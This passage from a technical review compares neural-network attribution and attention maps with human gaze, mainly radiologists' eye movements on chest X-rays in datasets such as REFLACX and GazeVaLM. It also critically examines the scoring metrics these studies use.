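The special training greatly changed the vision transformer's gradient map but barely changed a second map, which Fel and colleagues made by combining the model's attention weights across all layers, a method called attention rollout. The second map's correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.393 without the training and 0.38 with it. They conclude that the training affects how the model uses visual information in its decisions, but not how it allocates attention.

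The position of at least one modern network depends heavily on the choice of map, so the trend across the 84 networks may partly reflect that choice. Before harmonizing, the vision transformer's gradient map correlated with the human maps at only about 0.19 (28.7% of 0.66), half as well as its attention map. Scored by attention rollout, it would have ranked above DenseNet121, which scored 0.25. The whole ranking can't be redone this way because most of the other networks have no attention weights.

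### Attribution maps against built-in attention

In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) distinguish "passive" attention, their term for attribution maps, from "active" attention, which is built into the network. In the networks they tested, active attention was a trainable module that produces a mask and applies it to the picture or to the network's intermediate features.

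The study used only 25 pictures but measured human responses to them in six ways. In three tasks, the researchers recorded where people fixated as they viewed the pictures freely, searched for a named object or looked for whatever stood out. In the other three, people rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, and reproduced the position of a dot from memory. The researchers then extracted the pattern that the six resulting kinds of map had most in common and compared the networks' maps with it.

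The results depended on the type of attribution map. Maps made by guided backpropagation, which traces a category's score back to individual pixels and discards negative contributions, had an average correlation of 0.51 with the shared human pattern. The average was 0.38 for built-in attention and 0.27 for Grad-CAM and related methods, the most common kind of attribution map. So attribution maps can be more human-like than the attention a network actually uses, depending on the method. The highest single correlation, 0.71, came from AlexNet, a simple network from 2012.

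The method used to make the map explained 36% of the variation in agreement, more than the network's design (25%) or the pictures it was trained on (1.5%). The researchers chose the amount of blur that gave each kind of map its best score, so differences in sharpness are unlikely to explain the method's effect. With so few pictures, the exact ranking is less certain than the finding that the method matters a great deal. Studies that use only Grad-CAM, including that of Müller and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how much people and networks agree.

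Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the regions marked by a map are useful, which a match between human and network maps doesn't show. They darkened pictures except where a network's map was bright and showed them to people for 200 milliseconds. People recognised the content better when the map belonged to that picture than when it came from a different one. The benefit was larger for AlexNet's guided backpropagation maps than for its Grad-CAM maps. In the reverse test, networks did better on pictures masked with the matching human map. The regions that help people therefore overlap with those that help networks, at least for these pictures, although people and networks may use different features within the same region.

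### Training with and without labels

All the networks in that comparison had learned from labelled pictures. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, tested whether the labels make a difference. They trained 36 vision transformers on the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. Half learned to predict the labels, and the other half used DINO, a self-supervised method that needs no labels. DINO gives two copies of a network different crops of a picture and trains one copy to produce the same output as the other. This encourages the network to find whatever stays the same across views of a picture. Neither group received gaze data.

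The human recordings came from 104 people watching a 77-second video made up of 12 short clips with people in them. The researchers gave the video to the models one frame at a time and treated the brightest point in each head's attention map as its "gaze". They then measured the distance between two viewers, human or model, as

$$d_{ij}=\operatorname{median}_t\,\lVert v_i(t)-v_j(t)\rVert$$

where $v_i(t)$ is the point that viewer $i$ looks at on screen at time $t$. From these distances they worked out how far each head was from the typical human viewing pattern.

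At every size tested, the models trained without labels were much closer to people than those trained with labels. Among the largest models, with 12 layers, the five best heads of each DINO model were about as close to the typical pattern as the 27 adults without autism (no significant difference, p = 0.10). Every other group of models was significantly further away. Because the architecture and pictures were the same, the difference between models trained with and without labels must come from the training method.

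A close match here doesn't mean that the whole model attends like a person, just as it didn't for the Transformer captioning models scored on their best head. The comparison uses only the five best of each model's 72 heads, which raises the score for both kinds of model. When the researchers grouped 144 heads from the layers that matched gaze best, only 24 concentrated on the key points that people look at, mostly faces. Of the rest, 92 covered whole figures and 28 covered the background.

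Much of the match seems to depend on faces. The face heads were focused on faces 92% of the time, compared with 65% for the adults. In a second set of recordings, from 63 people watching 200 film clips, the DINO models again came close to people for dramas with human actors, but matched less well for cartoons and least well for nature films. The face heads also picked out the odd item in artificial displays, such as a shape with a different colour or orientation from the rest, so they detect more than faces.

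The models also lacked information that guides human gaze in a film. In one clip, two boys talk to each other, and the adults' gaze switched between them four times in six seconds. The face heads stayed mainly on the boy whose face was larger. They received each frame separately, so they could not detect the mouth and head movements that help people follow a conversation. The viewers also had nothing to classify. The study therefore shows that the training method affects whether some heads' attention resembles ordinary viewing, but it doesn't test whether training without labels brings a model's evidence for a category closer to a person's.

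## What eye tracking shows about how radiologists read chest X-rays

Reading a chest X-ray takes longer than recognising an object in a photograph, because signs of disease can be faint and may lie behind ribs, blood vessels or the heart. In *GazeVaLM*, Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026) recorded radiologists' eye movements as they described real chest X-rays aloud, and counted an average of 73 fixations in 26 seconds. Radiologists sometimes look straight at disease without reporting it, so their fixations don't always show the evidence behind a diagnosis. Researchers who compare radiologists with neural networks usually treat fixations as if they do.

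### How radiologists search the image

Radiologists read chest X-rays in a standard routine that starts with the airways and ends with any foreign material, and the routine includes a specific procedure for the lungs. Lee and colleagues explain that radiologists first view each lung as a whole to see whether it has expanded evenly. They then divide it into upper, middle and lower zones and check each for the faint white lines of normal lung tissue. Missing lines can mean a pneumothorax, in which air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall.

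Radiologists also compare the two sides of the chest, so a healthy side is part of the evidence. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the radiologists look first at a cloudy area at the base of the left lung, then at the same place on the right.

It is uncertain how closely radiologists' eye movements follow the routine. In *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest that radiologists may work through a mental checklist one finding at a time, report whatever they notice in no fixed order, or scan the whole image quickly and then concentrate on one finding. The researchers could not rule out any of these, so they labelled the same recordings according to each. Under the checklist account, a fixation belongs to the finding the radiologist is searching for at that moment. Under the no-fixed-order account, it counts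 towards every finding the radiologist has yet to finish describing.

Radiologists don't look closely at the whole lung. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to look for nodules, small round spots that can be early cancer. On a typical X-ray, the areas within about a degree of the three readers' gaze covered 47%, 62% and 68% of the lung. The share was smaller in a study of CT scans, which show the lungs as a stack of thin slices. Radiologists in that study searched an average of 26.7% of the lung tissue in just over three minutes, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

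In the CT study, 990 of 992 correct detections were within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked, so finding a nodule almost always required looking near it. But readers did not recognise every nodule within the area they searched; the weakest reader recognised 47% of them and the strongest 83%.

### Why radiologists miss findings

In the 1970s, Kundel, Nodine and their colleagues began using eye tracking to find out why radiologists overlook nodules on chest X-rays. They divided the misses into three types by how long the radiologist's gaze stayed near the nodule. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives their definitions and results.

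| Type of error | What the eye tracker records | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The radiologist never fixates the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition | Gaze stays within 2.8° of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% |
| Decision | Gaze stays within 2.8° of the nodule for more than 600 milliseconds | About 45% |

In a recognition error, the radiologist looks at the nodule but fails to pick it out from its surroundings. In a decision error, the radiologist notices something there but wrongly judges it harmless. By this count, radiologists had looked at or near about 70% of the nodules they missed.

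Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found that radiologists had looked at an even higher share of the nodules they missed. Seven experienced radiologists searched 120 chest images containing 81 nodules and missed 27% of the nodules. The researchers tracked the eyes of four of them on 45 of the images. These four fixated every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, about half as long as they spent on the nodules they found. The missed nodules were not significantly less conspicuous than the found ones on a measure that combined size, contrast and sharpness of outline.

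About 80% of radiologists' correct decisions that an area contained no nodule took less than a second, but they looked at 65% of the nodules they missed for longer than that. In a gaze map weighted by viewing time, an average missed nodule would be about half as bright as an average detected one but would still stand out from most of the healthy lung. A model map that marked the same nodule could therefore agree well with the gaze map even if the network reported a nodule and the radiologist did not.

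A radiologist's gaze can contain information about disease that is missing from their report. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, radiologists' performance improved by 16% when they looked at the image again with visual feedback based on where their gaze had lingered.

The boundary between recognition and decision errors is much less clear than the table suggests. An eye tracker records how long someone looked, but not whether they noticed anything. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues that a single cut-off for viewing time may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Manning and colleagues used a cut-off of one second rather than 600 milliseconds, which would reclassify some decision errors as recognition errors.

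Researchers choose how close a radiologist's gaze must come to a nodule for it to count as "looked at." A nodule 2.8° from the point of gaze falls outside the fovea, the area of sharpest vision, so some of the nodules counted this way may have appeared only as a slight blur.

The share of each type of error also changes with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors are the most common type when radiologists look for lung cancer on chest X-rays, but made up a relatively small proportion of errors in a CT study. Structures don't overlap in a CT slice as they do in an X-ray, which may make an abnormality easier to identify once a radiologist has found it. In a simulated flight through the colon, also based on CT, most errors were recognition errors and hardly any were search errors.

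### The gorilla in the lung scan

A radiologist can look at a faint nodule and reasonably dismiss it because it is easy to mistake for a blood vessel seen end-on. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew et al., 2013) tested whether radiologists also miss something unmistakable. In the study, 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules in five CT scans, which contained an average of ten nodules each, according to Radiology Today. The last scan also included an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

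The gorilla appeared in five consecutive slices out of 239, fading in and then out, according to National Geographic. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it. On average they had scrolled past it more than four times, and the eye tracker showed that most of them had looked directly at it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla* reports that all of them saw it when the researchers showed them the image again. Drew and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 people who had no medical training, and all of them missed the gorilla.

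Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while concentrating on another task. What people notice when they fixate on something depends partly on what they are looking for, and these radiologists were looking for nodules. A gaze map of that scan would have a bright patch over the gorilla even though most of the viewers did not notice it.

The experiment used a single altered scan and an object radiologists had no reason to expect, a gorilla, so it does not measure how often they overlook real disease. The evidence on whether expertise helps is also limited. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object. The odds of missing it were 1.33 times as high for novices,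 but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so the true difference could be zero or fairly large.

### Recordings of radiologists at work

Most comparisons between radiologists and networks on chest X-rays use one of two public datasets that combine gaze recordings with dictation. Karargyris and colleagues made one of them with a single radiologist. The dataset's 1,083 X-rays come from emergency patients in the MIMIC-CXR collection, with roughly equal numbers of normal, pneumonia and heart failure cases. The radiologist read up to 30 images per session at their usual workstation, while a Gazepoint GP3 tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second. Speech-recognition software transcribed the dictation and timestamped each word, and the researchers then corrected the text by hand.

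The radiologist made significantly more fixations on X-rays from patients with either disease than on normal ones, mainly over the lungs and heart. The number of fixations therefore gives some information about the diagnosis. Because only one radiologist took part, we can't tell which viewing patterns are common to radiologists and which are one person's habits.

The radiologist also had less information than the people who made the diagnoses. Karargyris and colleagues took the disease labels from hospital discharge records, which reflect laboratory tests and bedside examinations. The radiologist knew only that the patients came from an emergency department. The radiologist's reports rarely named pneumonia or heart failure, and instead described visible signs such as cloudy areas in the lung. A network trained on the discharge labels therefore learns to predict diagnoses that the radiologist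 was not quite trying to make.

REFLACX, by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, is larger and has five readers, all specialists in chest imaging. It contains 3,032 usable gaze recordings, made with an EyeLink 1000 Plus tracker, for 2,616 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Only 109 of the X-rays were read by all five radiologists. The other 2,507 have one reader each, so studies of agreement between radiologists can use only the 109.

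The recordings start when the X-ray appears, so they include the time radiologists spend looking at it before they dictate. As in the other dataset, each transcribed word has a timestamp. After dictating, the radiologists chose the abnormalities from a list, drew an ellipse around each one and rated how certain they were.

Comparing gaze with the ellipses shows how well gaze points to disease. On X-rays with at least one ellipse, the gaze map had an average correlation of 0.380 with the marked areas. The average gaze of all the radiologists, fitted to the position of each patient's lungs, had a correlation of 0.326 with them. Gaze on a particular X-ray therefore contains extra information about where its abnormalities are, but most of the match comes from the usual viewing pattern.

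Cardiff University's *Knowing where to look* describes a dataset with many more viewers for each image. It contains over 100,000 eye movements by 13 radiologists on fewer than 200 chest X-rays, or more than 500 per image. The researchers used the recordings to train CXRSalNet, a model that predicts fixations on chest X-rays.

GazeVaLM, the dataset from Wong and colleagues, includes 16 radiologists and 60 X-rays. Thirty of the X-rays are real, and an image generator made the other 30 from the written reports of the real ones. The radiologists first described what they saw, without knowing that any images were synthetic. About ten days later, they viewed the images again and judged whether each was real.

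When the task changed, the radiologists' average number of fixations on the real X-rays fell from 73 to 26 and their viewing time fell from 26 seconds to 9, but the average fixation still lasted about 275 milliseconds. These figures are approximate because their source table lists 21 participants for the first task and 18 for the second, instead of 16.

Wong and colleagues gave the same two tasks to six VLMs, including GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro, and recorded their diagnoses and stated confidence. Radiologists correctly judged whether an image was real 80.1% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 71.7%, and the weakest scored 50%, which is chance level. The dataset includes the models' answers but not their attention maps, so researchers can use it to compare what people and models concluded, but not which parts of the image they used.

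### Linking speech to gaze

To match fixations to a spoken finding, researchers need to know how long before naming the finding the radiologist was looking at it. Using 200 of the REFLACX X-rays, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues calculated what share of the radiologist's gaze fell inside the ellipse marking an abnormality at different times before the radiologist mentioned it. The share was highest about 2.5 seconds before the mention.

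Lee and colleagues therefore assign to each finding the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before its mention. But some of the relevant looking may happen earlier than the peak at 2.5 seconds. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* tested windows that began 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds before the mention, at the start of the previous sentence, or at the start of the recording.

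The choice of window can change which part of the lungs is linked to a finding. Suppose a radiologist looks at fluid at the base of the left lung 8 seconds into the recording, checks the right side for comparison at 10 seconds and says "left pleural effusion" at 12. The 2.5 seconds before those words include only the look at the healthy right side, while a 5-second window includes both sides, and the timing alone doesn't show which has the fluid.

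Speech also provides no label for a finding that the radiologist looked at but never mentioned. Manning and colleagues recorded long looks at missed nodules, and labelling by speech would either leave those looks unlabelled or attach them to whatever the radiologist named next.

### How far radiologists agree

Radiologists often disagree about what an X-ray shows, so we should expect some differences in their gaze. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues measured agreement among five radiologists with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 50 X-rays that all five read in the second phase of the study, kappa was 0.55 for an enlarged heart outline and 0.50 for consolidation, in which material such as fluid fills the air spaces. It was only 0.25 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and 0.10 for pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid. Some of the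 low values may be due to the finding being rare in the sample.

As part of their work on GazeX, a model trained on gaze, Lee and colleagues compared how five radiologists read the same 41 REFLACX images. They correlated the radiologists' gaze positions over the course of each reading and found an average correlation of 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position. Squaring these values gives the share of variation in one radiologist's gaze position that another's accounts for, which is about 30% horizontally and 34% vertically.

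That is moderate agreement on a demanding test, because the correlation takes timing into account. Two radiologists who examine the same places in opposite orders could have identical gaze maps but a low correlation between their paths. The correlation can also be high when one person's gaze is always slightly to the left of the other's, since it measures whether the positions change together, not whether they coincide.

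When Lee and colleagues ignored timing and compared maps, the average similarity between radiologists was above 90%. This figure makes the radiologists sound almost interchangeable, but much of it comes from the method. The maps were not ordinary gaze maps. The researchers grouped the fixations into clusters and replaced each cluster with a smooth blob, which removes small differences. They also used cosine similarity, which treats each map as a list of values and divides the sum of the products by the lengths of the two lists:

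$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_p A(p)\,B(p)}{\sqrt{\sum_p A(p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p B(p)^2}}$$

Cosine similarity doesn't subtract each map's mean first, as Pearson correlation does, so any attention spread over the same broad area counts as agreement. In the four-cell maps [5 4 4 3] and [3 4 4 5], each viewer looked most where the other looked least. Their Pearson correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is 62/66, or 0.94.

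Lee and colleagues found that all five radiologists spent most of their time looking at the central part of the image, which contains the lungs and heart. Two radiologists who did this would have fairly high cosine similarity even if they concentrated on different abnormalities. Shared habits, such as starting in the same place, also raise the correlations between gaze paths, so neither measure separates agreement about the evidence for a particular finding from these habits.

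### How boxes on the image change where radiologists look

In the recordings described so far, radiologists read without help from a computer. But many hospitals use software that draws boxes around suspected abnormalities. Matsumoto and colleagues tested whether these boxes change radiologists' gaze.

The three radiologists, with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience, each read 180 X-rays twice. A single nodule or mass was present in 120 of the X-rays. In the first session, the radiologists saw boxes that they believed came from an AI system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves to produce those rates. In the second session, at least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes. The main analysis covers the 96 X-rays in which a box correctly marked the nodule.

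| Measure | Change with boxes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | +4.9 s | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Time until gaze reached the nodule | −1.3 s | −2.1 to −0.5 |
| Time spent looking at the nodule | +1.3 s | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| Length of the gaze path | +2,076 pixels | 1,337 to 2,816 |
| Share of the lung covered by gaze | +10.5 percentage points | 8.6 to 12.4 |

The boxes led the radiologists to look at the nodule sooner and for longer. The radiologists also searched more of the lung, so the boxes did not simply replace their own search.

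Because the boxes always came in the first session, practice could explain some of these changes. Radiologists used to the task might read faster and search less the second time. Practice, or memory of the images, should also have helped them reach the nodule sooner in the second session, but they took longer to reach it. Their earlier first look at the nodule with the boxes is therefore the best evidence that the boxes guided their gaze.

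The wider search may not occur with other kinds of image. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their result with a mammogram study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support also spent longer looking at lesions but covered less of the breast.

The effect of a missing box differed sharply between readers. Twelve of the X-rays showed a nodule but had no box. The radiologist with five years of experience found eight of these nodules in the session without boxes, but only two in the session where other X-rays had boxes. This radiologist seems to have treated the absence of a box as a sign that the lung was clear. The other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes, finding eight instead of seven and seven instead of five. The study had too few images and readers to show how common either response is.

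Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues hope to collect gaze on a large scale during ordinary work in reading rooms. If the screens there display boxes from detection software, the recorded gaze will partly follow the boxes. A network that marks the same places as the software would then appear to agree with radiologists' independent judgement, even though some of that agreement came from the software.

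## Grad-CAM compared with five radiologists on chest X-rays

In 2021, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used the REFLACX recordings to compare chest X-ray classifiers with five radiologists on 91 X-rays that all five had read. The classifiers had learned from labelled images, without gaze data. The researchers concluded that a network's map can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is, once centre bias is controlled for, but their scores support a weaker claim.

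They cited three earlier medical studies that had compared Grad-CAM with human viewing. Karargyris and colleagues had compared the maps with gaze on chest X-rays visually, without scoring them. The other two, one on iris recognition and one on retinal images, used tasks with only two possible answers, and neither had a strong baseline for viewing habits.

### Classifiers with and without attention gates

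The researchers trained their networks on frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to predict its 14 labels. The training data excluded all images of patients whose X-rays the radiologists had read. Some networks were plain convolutional networks, and the others also had two attention gates. An attention gate is a small module that computes a mask over the image and multiplies the network's intermediate features by it, so regions where the mask is low contribute less to the output. A gated network therefore provides two masks, shared by all labels, and a Grad-CAM map for each label.

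The researchers trained each type of network five times. They measured AUC, which is how well a network separates X-rays with a finding from those without it. The average AUC over the 14 labels was 0.774 without gates and 0.769 with them. Both types were moderately accurate, and their accuracy was so similar that it is unlikely to explain differences between their maps.

### Merging 14 maps into one

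To compare a network with a radiologist's single gaze map, the researchers merged the Grad-CAM maps $L^c$ for the labels $c$ into one map $M$ by taking a weighted average:

$$M=\frac{\sum_c \psi_c\,L^c}{\sum_c \psi_c}$$

They tried three ways of setting the weights $\psi_c$:

- *Thresholded* merging gives a weight of 1 to each label the network considers more likely than not, and 0 to the rest. If no label qualifies, it uses the "No Finding" map alone.
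- *Weighted* merging uses the network's probability for each label.
- *Uniform* merging gives every label the same weight.

Suppose a network with only three labels gives an X-ray an 80% probability of fluid around the lungs, 40% of pneumonia and 5% of a fracture. Thresholded merging uses only the fluid map. Weighted merging gives the three maps weights of 64%, 32% and 4%. Uniform merging gives each map a third of the weight, including the one for the unlikely fracture.

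### An outline of the lungs scores as well as a radiologist

The researchers scored every map against the average gaze of four radiologists, and scored the fifth radiologist's gaze the same way to get a human ceiling. For a baseline, they used software to find the lungs and drew the tightest outline without dents that enclosed both. The area inside the outline includes the heart and has a uniform value, so the baseline contains no information about disease.

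| Map | NCC | AUC | Shuffled NCC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.790 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | 0.735 | −0.187 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM without gates, thresholded | 0.252 | 0.596 | −0.035 | 0.510 |
| Grad-CAM without gates, weighted | 0.408 | 0.683 | −0.060 | 0.521 |
| Grad-CAM without gates, uniform | 0.437 | 0.696 | −0.067 | 0.522 |
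| Grad-CAM with gates, thresholded | 0.194 | 0.583 | −0.002 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM with gates, weighted | 0.299 | 0.672 | 0.027 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM with gates, uniform | 0.343 | 0.678 | 0.029 | 0.529 |
| Mask from attention gate 1 | 0.254 | 0.672 | −0.032 | 0.514 |
| Mask from attention gate 2 | 0.359 | 0.684 | −0.007 | 0.522 |

The NCC and AUC columns contain uncorrected scores. The paper's own table labels them as shuffled scores, but the text makes clear that this is a mistake.

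On uncorrected NCC, the lung outline scored 0.637 and another radiologist 0.632, a difference well within the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues found that radiologists look longest at the central part of the image, so any map that fills this area, as the lung outline does, will correlate well with gaze. The outline and the radiologist differed more clearly on AUC, probably because the outline can't rank a suspicious patch above the healthy lung around it.

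All eight model maps scored below the lung outline on both uncorrected measures. The best of them, the uniform map from the network without gates, had an NCC of 0.437. These scores mostly show how well a map fills the chest, so the researchers based their conclusion on the shuffled scores.

### What the shuffled scores show

A shuffled NCC of zero means a map matches the radiologists' gaze on one X-ray no better than it matches their average gaze across all X-rays. By this measure, the lung outline fell to last place. The uniform map from the gated network had the highest score of the model maps, 0.029, almost the same as the 0.028 for another radiologist. Both scores had a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.055.

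On shuffled AUC, the same model map scored 0.529 (confidence interval 0.521 to 0.538) and another radiologist scored 0.558 (0.547 to 0.568), so the intervals do not overlap. In the abstract, the researchers claim parity on only one measure. In the conclusion, they drop this limit and write that the maps "excel at highlighting the specific areas in each CXR" that radiologists look at more than usual.

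The equal shuffled NCC scores come from very different pairs of correlations. Each score is one correlation minus another, and both can be calculated from the published scores.

| Map | Correlation with gaze on the same X-ray | Correlation with average gaze | Difference (shuffled NCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | 0.824 | −0.187 |
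| Grad-CAM without gates, uniform | 0.437 | 0.504 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM with gates, uniform | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.029 |

Another radiologist's gaze matched the target almost twice as well as the best model map did. It also matched the average gaze almost twice as well. Shuffled NCC subtracts the match with the average gaze, so the radiologist and the model got the same score.

Partial correlation gives a fairer comparison because it removes the average gaze from both maps. The study doesn't report it, but the published averages are enough for a rough estimate. If every pair of radiologists agreed equally well, the average map of four radiologists would correlate with the average gaze at about 0.76. The partial correlation with that four-person map would then be about 0.33 for another radiologist and 0.17 for the best model map. With any value from 0.70 to 0.85 in place of 0.76, the model still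 reaches about half the human level. On shuffled AUC, the radiologist scores 0.058 above chance and the model 0.029, which is also half.

By the same estimate, an exact copy of the four-person map would score about 1 − 0.76 = 0.24 on shuffled NCC, more than eight times the score of either the radiologist or the model. One radiologist's gaze predicts little of what was unusual about the others' gaze on an X-ray, so a model can match the radiologist on this measure with a very low score. The best model map does contain some information about where radiologists look on a particular X-ray, but a score of 0.029 is too low to justify the word "excel".

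The researchers also concluded that attention gates make maps more like human attention. With uniform merging, the gates raised shuffled NCC from −0.067 to 0.029, but they lowered the correlation with the radiologists' gaze from 0.437 to 0.343. Shuffled NCC rose because the correlation with the average gaze fell even more. On shuffled AUC, the network scored 0.529 with gates and 0.522 without them, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gates may still have helped, since the estimated partial correlation is 0.17 with them and 0.09 without them.

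### The best-matching map doesn't explain a single decision

When a network reports fluid around the lungs, a clinician would want to know which part of the image led to that result. The Grad-CAM map for fluid is meant to show this, unlike the uniform map, which averages the fluid map with 13 others, many of them for findings the network may have classified as absent.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that uniform merging worked best because radiologists have to look for every abnormality, including those that turn out to be absent. This is plausible, and it would make the uniform map more like a record of places to check than an explanation of a diagnosis. Averaging 14 maps also produces a broader, smoother map, which may have helped it match the similarly broad and smooth average gaze of four radiologists.

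Thresholded maps are closer to explaining the network's output, since they include only the labels it rated as likely. For the gated network, the thresholded map scored −0.002 on shuffled NCC and 0.512 on shuffled AUC, barely above chance. The two attention masks, which directly affect the network's calculations, scored no higher than zero on shuffled NCC. Agreement with the radiologists' gaze was therefore weakest for the maps most closely tied to the network's output or calculations.

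None of these comparisons pairs the network's map for a single finding, such as fluid, with where the radiologist looked while assessing that finding.

### Agreement on normal and abnormal X-rays

The researchers also split the X-rays into 74 abnormal and 17 normal ones, counting an X-ray as abnormal if most of the five radiologists had selected at least one abnormality. The table shows the scores for another radiologist and for the best model map, the uniform one from the gated network.

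| Measure | Radiologist, abnormal | Model, abnormal | Radiologist, normal | Model, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled NCC | 0.048 | 0.045 | −0.056 | −0.047 |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.566 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.497 |

Both the radiologist and the model scored higher on abnormal X-rays. The lung outline's scores hardly changed, so the increase is unlikely to come from a change in the tendency to look at the chest as a whole.

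Radiologists have a reason to look longer at the same place when an X-ray shows an abnormality. If there is a cloudy patch at the base of the right lung, several of them will probably return to it, and their gaze maps will be brighter there than usual. A network that has learned to detect such patches may highlight it too. On a clear X-ray, the radiologists still search both lungs, but one may linger near the heart and another near the collarbones. Their gaze maps then share mostly the usual search pattern, which the shuffled scores remove.

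The network's map is also harder to interpret on a normal X-ray. Grad-CAM may show only faint evidence for any disease, but correlation ignores a map's overall brightness, so a few weak traces can affect the score as much as a strong response to a real abnormality.

On normal X-rays, the model's shuffled AUC was at chance, while another radiologist's was slightly above it (0.532, confidence interval 0.511 to 0.553). Radiologists may therefore share some viewing habits on healthy images that the model's map doesn't capture, such as looking twice at a prominent blood vessel. This is uncertain because there were only 17 normal X-rays.

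The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of images, and about 81% of the X-rays in the study were abnormal. If half had been normal, the same results would have averaged to a shuffled NCC of about zero for both the radiologist and the model. Agreement of this kind should be even lower in a hospital where most X-rays are normal.

### Other comparisons with radiologists' gaze

Kim, Zhou and Lipton published *Do You See What I See?*, another quantitative comparison of this kind on chest X-rays, in the same year as Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first. *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kim, Zhou and Lipton used one radiologist's gaze and scored agreement by structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. Duan and colleagues report that Kim's study covered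 six ways of making attribution maps, and that the maps matched gaze significantly better when the network's prediction was correct.

Agreement may be better on correct predictions because attending to the right region helps a network, or because an obvious abnormality is both easier to classify and more likely to hold a radiologist's gaze. With only one radiologist, the comparison also can't measure how closely radiologists agree with each other, so there is no human benchmark for the network's agreement.

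Such comparisons are still rare. Moradizeyveh and colleagues reviewed 31 studies from 2018 to 2023 that combined machine learning with the gaze of medical experts. They listed only one, by Kim, Zhou and Lipton, as mainly about assessing attribution maps. Most of the others use gaze to train a model or to study the experts themselves. The reviewers call for more research comparing vision transformers with human search patterns.

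*I-AI* (2023) describes heat maps from ordinary class activation methods as "bad and unreliable" compared with radiologists' gaze. This is weak evidence about classifiers in general, because the judgement is based on example images and the paper presents a gaze-trained model as the better alternative.

A later study with REFLACX data, *A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models* (Ghelichkhan and Tasdizen, 2025), links gaze to individual sentences in the radiologists' reports. It compared two models that draw boxes around abnormalities. One, an object detector, looks for 14 kinds of abnormality using only the image. The other, a phrase-grounding model, also receives text from the radiologist's report and draws a box around what the text describes. Both models learned from abnormalities that radiologists had marked, not from gaze.

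For each sentence, the researchers took the fixations from 1.5 seconds before the radiologist began to say it until the end of the sentence. They turned these into a gaze map, removed the dimmer areas and small spots, and drew a rectangle around the rest. They then measured how much of each predicted box $P$ fell inside this gaze box $E$:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{|E\cap P|}{|P|}$$

This measure, the containment ratio, averaged 47.6% for the phrase-grounding model and 25.7% for the object detector. It was 74.8% for the boxes that the radiologists themselves had marked around abnormalities. Both models fell well short of this human reference, even though the measure is lenient.

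The containment ratio is lenient because a large gaze box can contain almost any prediction. In one of the study's examples, the model's box for a possible thickening of the lining at the top of the lungs had a perfect containment ratio, but its overlap with the radiologist's marked box was only about 27% of the area the two boxes covered together. The study reports no score for a fixed box in the middle of the chest, so it is unclear how much of the containment comes from the usual viewing pattern.

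Ghelichkhan and Tasdizen conclude that the phrase-grounding model is more explainable. But the text that model receives often states where the abnormality is, for example "left lower lobe", and comes from a radiologist who has already found it. The object detector has to find the abnormality without this help. Its lower score may mean that it often failed to find the abnormality, not that it used worse evidence when it succeeded. In addition, the boxes are the models' answers, so they don't show which parts of the image led to those answers.

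Researchers have compared radiologists' answers with those of the latest general-purpose VLMs, but they have not yet compared radiologists' gaze with the models' maps on the same chest X-rays. Wong and colleagues tested six models through a chat interface, which does not expose the internal calculations needed to produce attention weights and Grad-CAM maps.

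## Model maps compared with the abnormalities radiologists mark

Gaze recordings include everything a radiologist looked at on a chest X-ray, whether or not it turned out to matter. Researchers can instead ask radiologists to outline or box each abnormality, then test whether the model map for that finding marks the same place. These marks show the radiologist's conclusion but not the search that led to it. In the REFLACX recordings, radiologists' gaze only loosely matched the areas they marked.

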